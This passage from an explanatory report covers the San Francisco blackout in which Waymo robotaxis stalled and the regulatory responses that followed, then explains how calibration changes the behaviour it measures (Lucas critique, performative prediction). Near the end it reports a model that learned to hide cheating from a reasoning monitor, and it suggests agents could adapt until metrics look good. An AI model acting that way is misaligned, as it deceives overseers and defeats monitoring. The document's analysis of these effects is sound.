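| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped robotaxi delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems |

The two filings don't fully agree. Waymo said there were no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, but the city's records show a robotaxi in firefighters' way at 2:20 pm. The city counted 42 separate incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports. It also says it can't cleanly separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

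Dispatchers faced a second queue on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. They called it 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. On 8 June 2025, five calls totalling 38 minutes had already failed to bring an effective response until the mayor texted the company. Hold times on the line would have been easy to monitor, and they showed the problem about six months earlier.

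More than 96% of the 1,593 long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, reporting on a city hearing in March 2026, wrote that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, gives a similar figure for stalled robotaxis. Both seem to have counted stops as cars, because only 829 of Waymo's cars were in the area.

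At the hearing, Waymo apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first, in addition to the alert for sudden rises in requests and the marking of blacked-out regions. It would not disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars, or when it would have more capacity. Without that ratio, nobody outside the company can work out how large an outage it could now handle. Waymo also sent its new outage information to the whole fleet. That makes sense for a safety fix, but it probably means that there will be no cars using the old rules to compare against in the next blackout.

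Outside critics focused on scale. In the Insurance Journal article, Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for backup remote staff, and she and Philip Koopman both wanted fleets above a certain size to need extra permits. The city asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet. Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor sorting and assignment of requests could compound delays beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He labelled this speculation and wrote it before Waymo published its explanation.

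Regulators have so far added little about the cause. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a larger service area that August, after the commission's staff had asked for more detail on how Waymo protects riders during disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in its objection, but the staff ruled its concerns outside the scope of the review. The commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), from September, dealt with exemptions, permits and airports, and did not list the blackout among its issues.

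The legislature went further with a new state law that requires stronger operator support from 2028 and allows fines when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analysed a June draft that would have required enough staff to respond immediately to every call. For the refund reviewers, a similar rule would require enough staff for the worst surge every day of the year. The committee also warned that the draft defined a fleetwide emergency so broadly that notifications of minor incidents could overwhelm emergency services.

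The record therefore shows a spike in requests, a backlog, slow answers and stopped cars. The backlog may also have generated more requests, as resubmission did in the refund example. Cars were blocking other cars, and if a blocked car also asks for help, each unanswered request leads to more. The peak in reports after the service had stopped would fit that explanation, but it would fit equally well with ordinary congestion or with people reporting cars that had been stuck for an hour. Waymo could settle the question by publishing the number of requests per car.

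ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars were involved in gridlock again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations. Fixes can be narrow, and an alert for requests about dark traffic signals may be of little use in a holiday crowd.

A separate problem on freeways followed a similar course. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) describes a six-week recall that summer, in which Waymo updated its software to better handle construction and road closures. On 17 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving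 on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

### When calibration changes the behaviour it measured

Besides the external changes described so far, the calibration itself causes some changes. For example, R1 sends refunds above \$500 to a reviewer, so customers who learn this have a reason to claim \$499.

Suppose the retailer's records show that the agents settle 30 claims an hour between \$400 and \$500 alone. The retailer lowers the limit from \$500 to \$400 and expects the reviewers' load to rise from 48 cases an hour to 78. But if 20 of those claims came from customers who were deliberately staying under the old limit, those customers will now ask for \$399. The reviewers will get only 58 cases an hour, and the agents will still settle the claims that most needed review alone.

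The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about government policy in 1976. Economists had estimated how inflation and unemployment moved together and used those estimates to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the estimates reflected decisions people had made under the old policy, and that people would decide differently under a new one. His remedy was to model the decisions themselves. In the refund simulation, that means giving simulated customers an aim and letting them choose how much to claim, instead of drawing amounts from old records. It is hard to know what real customers want and how much they know about the rules.

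Many operators simply refit after each change and hope that the process settles down. Performative prediction, a theory that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives conditions under which it does. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that people and agents produce while the setting $\theta$ is in force. Each refit picks the setting that would have done best on the data from the last one:

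$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\bigl[\ell(z;\theta)\bigr].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how badly a setting does on one piece of data $z$. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is how far the data can shift when the setting changes by one unit, $\beta$ is an upper bound on how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data, and $\gamma$ is the loss's minimum curvature. Each refit multiplies the distance to a stable setting by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so refitting converges if this ratio is below 1.

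For a forecast scored by its squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so only the sensitivity determines whether repeated refitting converges. Suppose the retailer forecasts escalations and schedules reviewers to match, and the agents escalate more cases when reviewers have spare time. The stable forecast is 48 an hour, but the retailer starts at 68. If each extra case in the forecast leads to half an extra escalation, later refits give 58, 53 and 50.5. If it leads to 1.2 extra escalations, they give 72, 77 and 83, because each increase in the forecast causes a larger increase in escalations.

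Refitting can converge on a bad setting. With the limit at \$500, every refit may show that large claims are mostly honest, because dishonest customers now claim less than that. The theorem also assumes that the data depend only on the current setting and shift in proportion to it. Agents that remember earlier rules violate the first assumption. The refund queue violates the second, because at the tipping point a small change in a setting can make a short queue grow out of control.

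Good evidence shows that people adapt to thresholds. In Colombia, officials used a poverty score to decide which households qualified for welfare. After the scoring formula became widely known, an unusual number of households scored just under the cutoff. For software, the 2020 paper "Performative Prediction" simulated applicants who adjust their details to get a loan. With repeated refitting, the model settled only when the adjustments were small.

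Language models can also adapt to a monitor. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalized a model during training for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. The refund agents aren't trained while deployed, so they would adapt more slowly, through notes they keep in memory or staff who rewrite prompts until the weekly figures look good. A provider that trains its next model on their logs could speed up this adaptation.

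The retailer can look for adaptation directly. If it usually gets about as many claims between \$450 and \$500 as between \$500 and \$550, a growing surplus in the lower band suggests that customers have learned the limit. It can also estimate the sensitivity by testing a new limit on a random tenth of customers before applying it to everyone, and measuring how claims change. The estimate will probably be too low, because customers need time to discover a new rule and tell each other about it.
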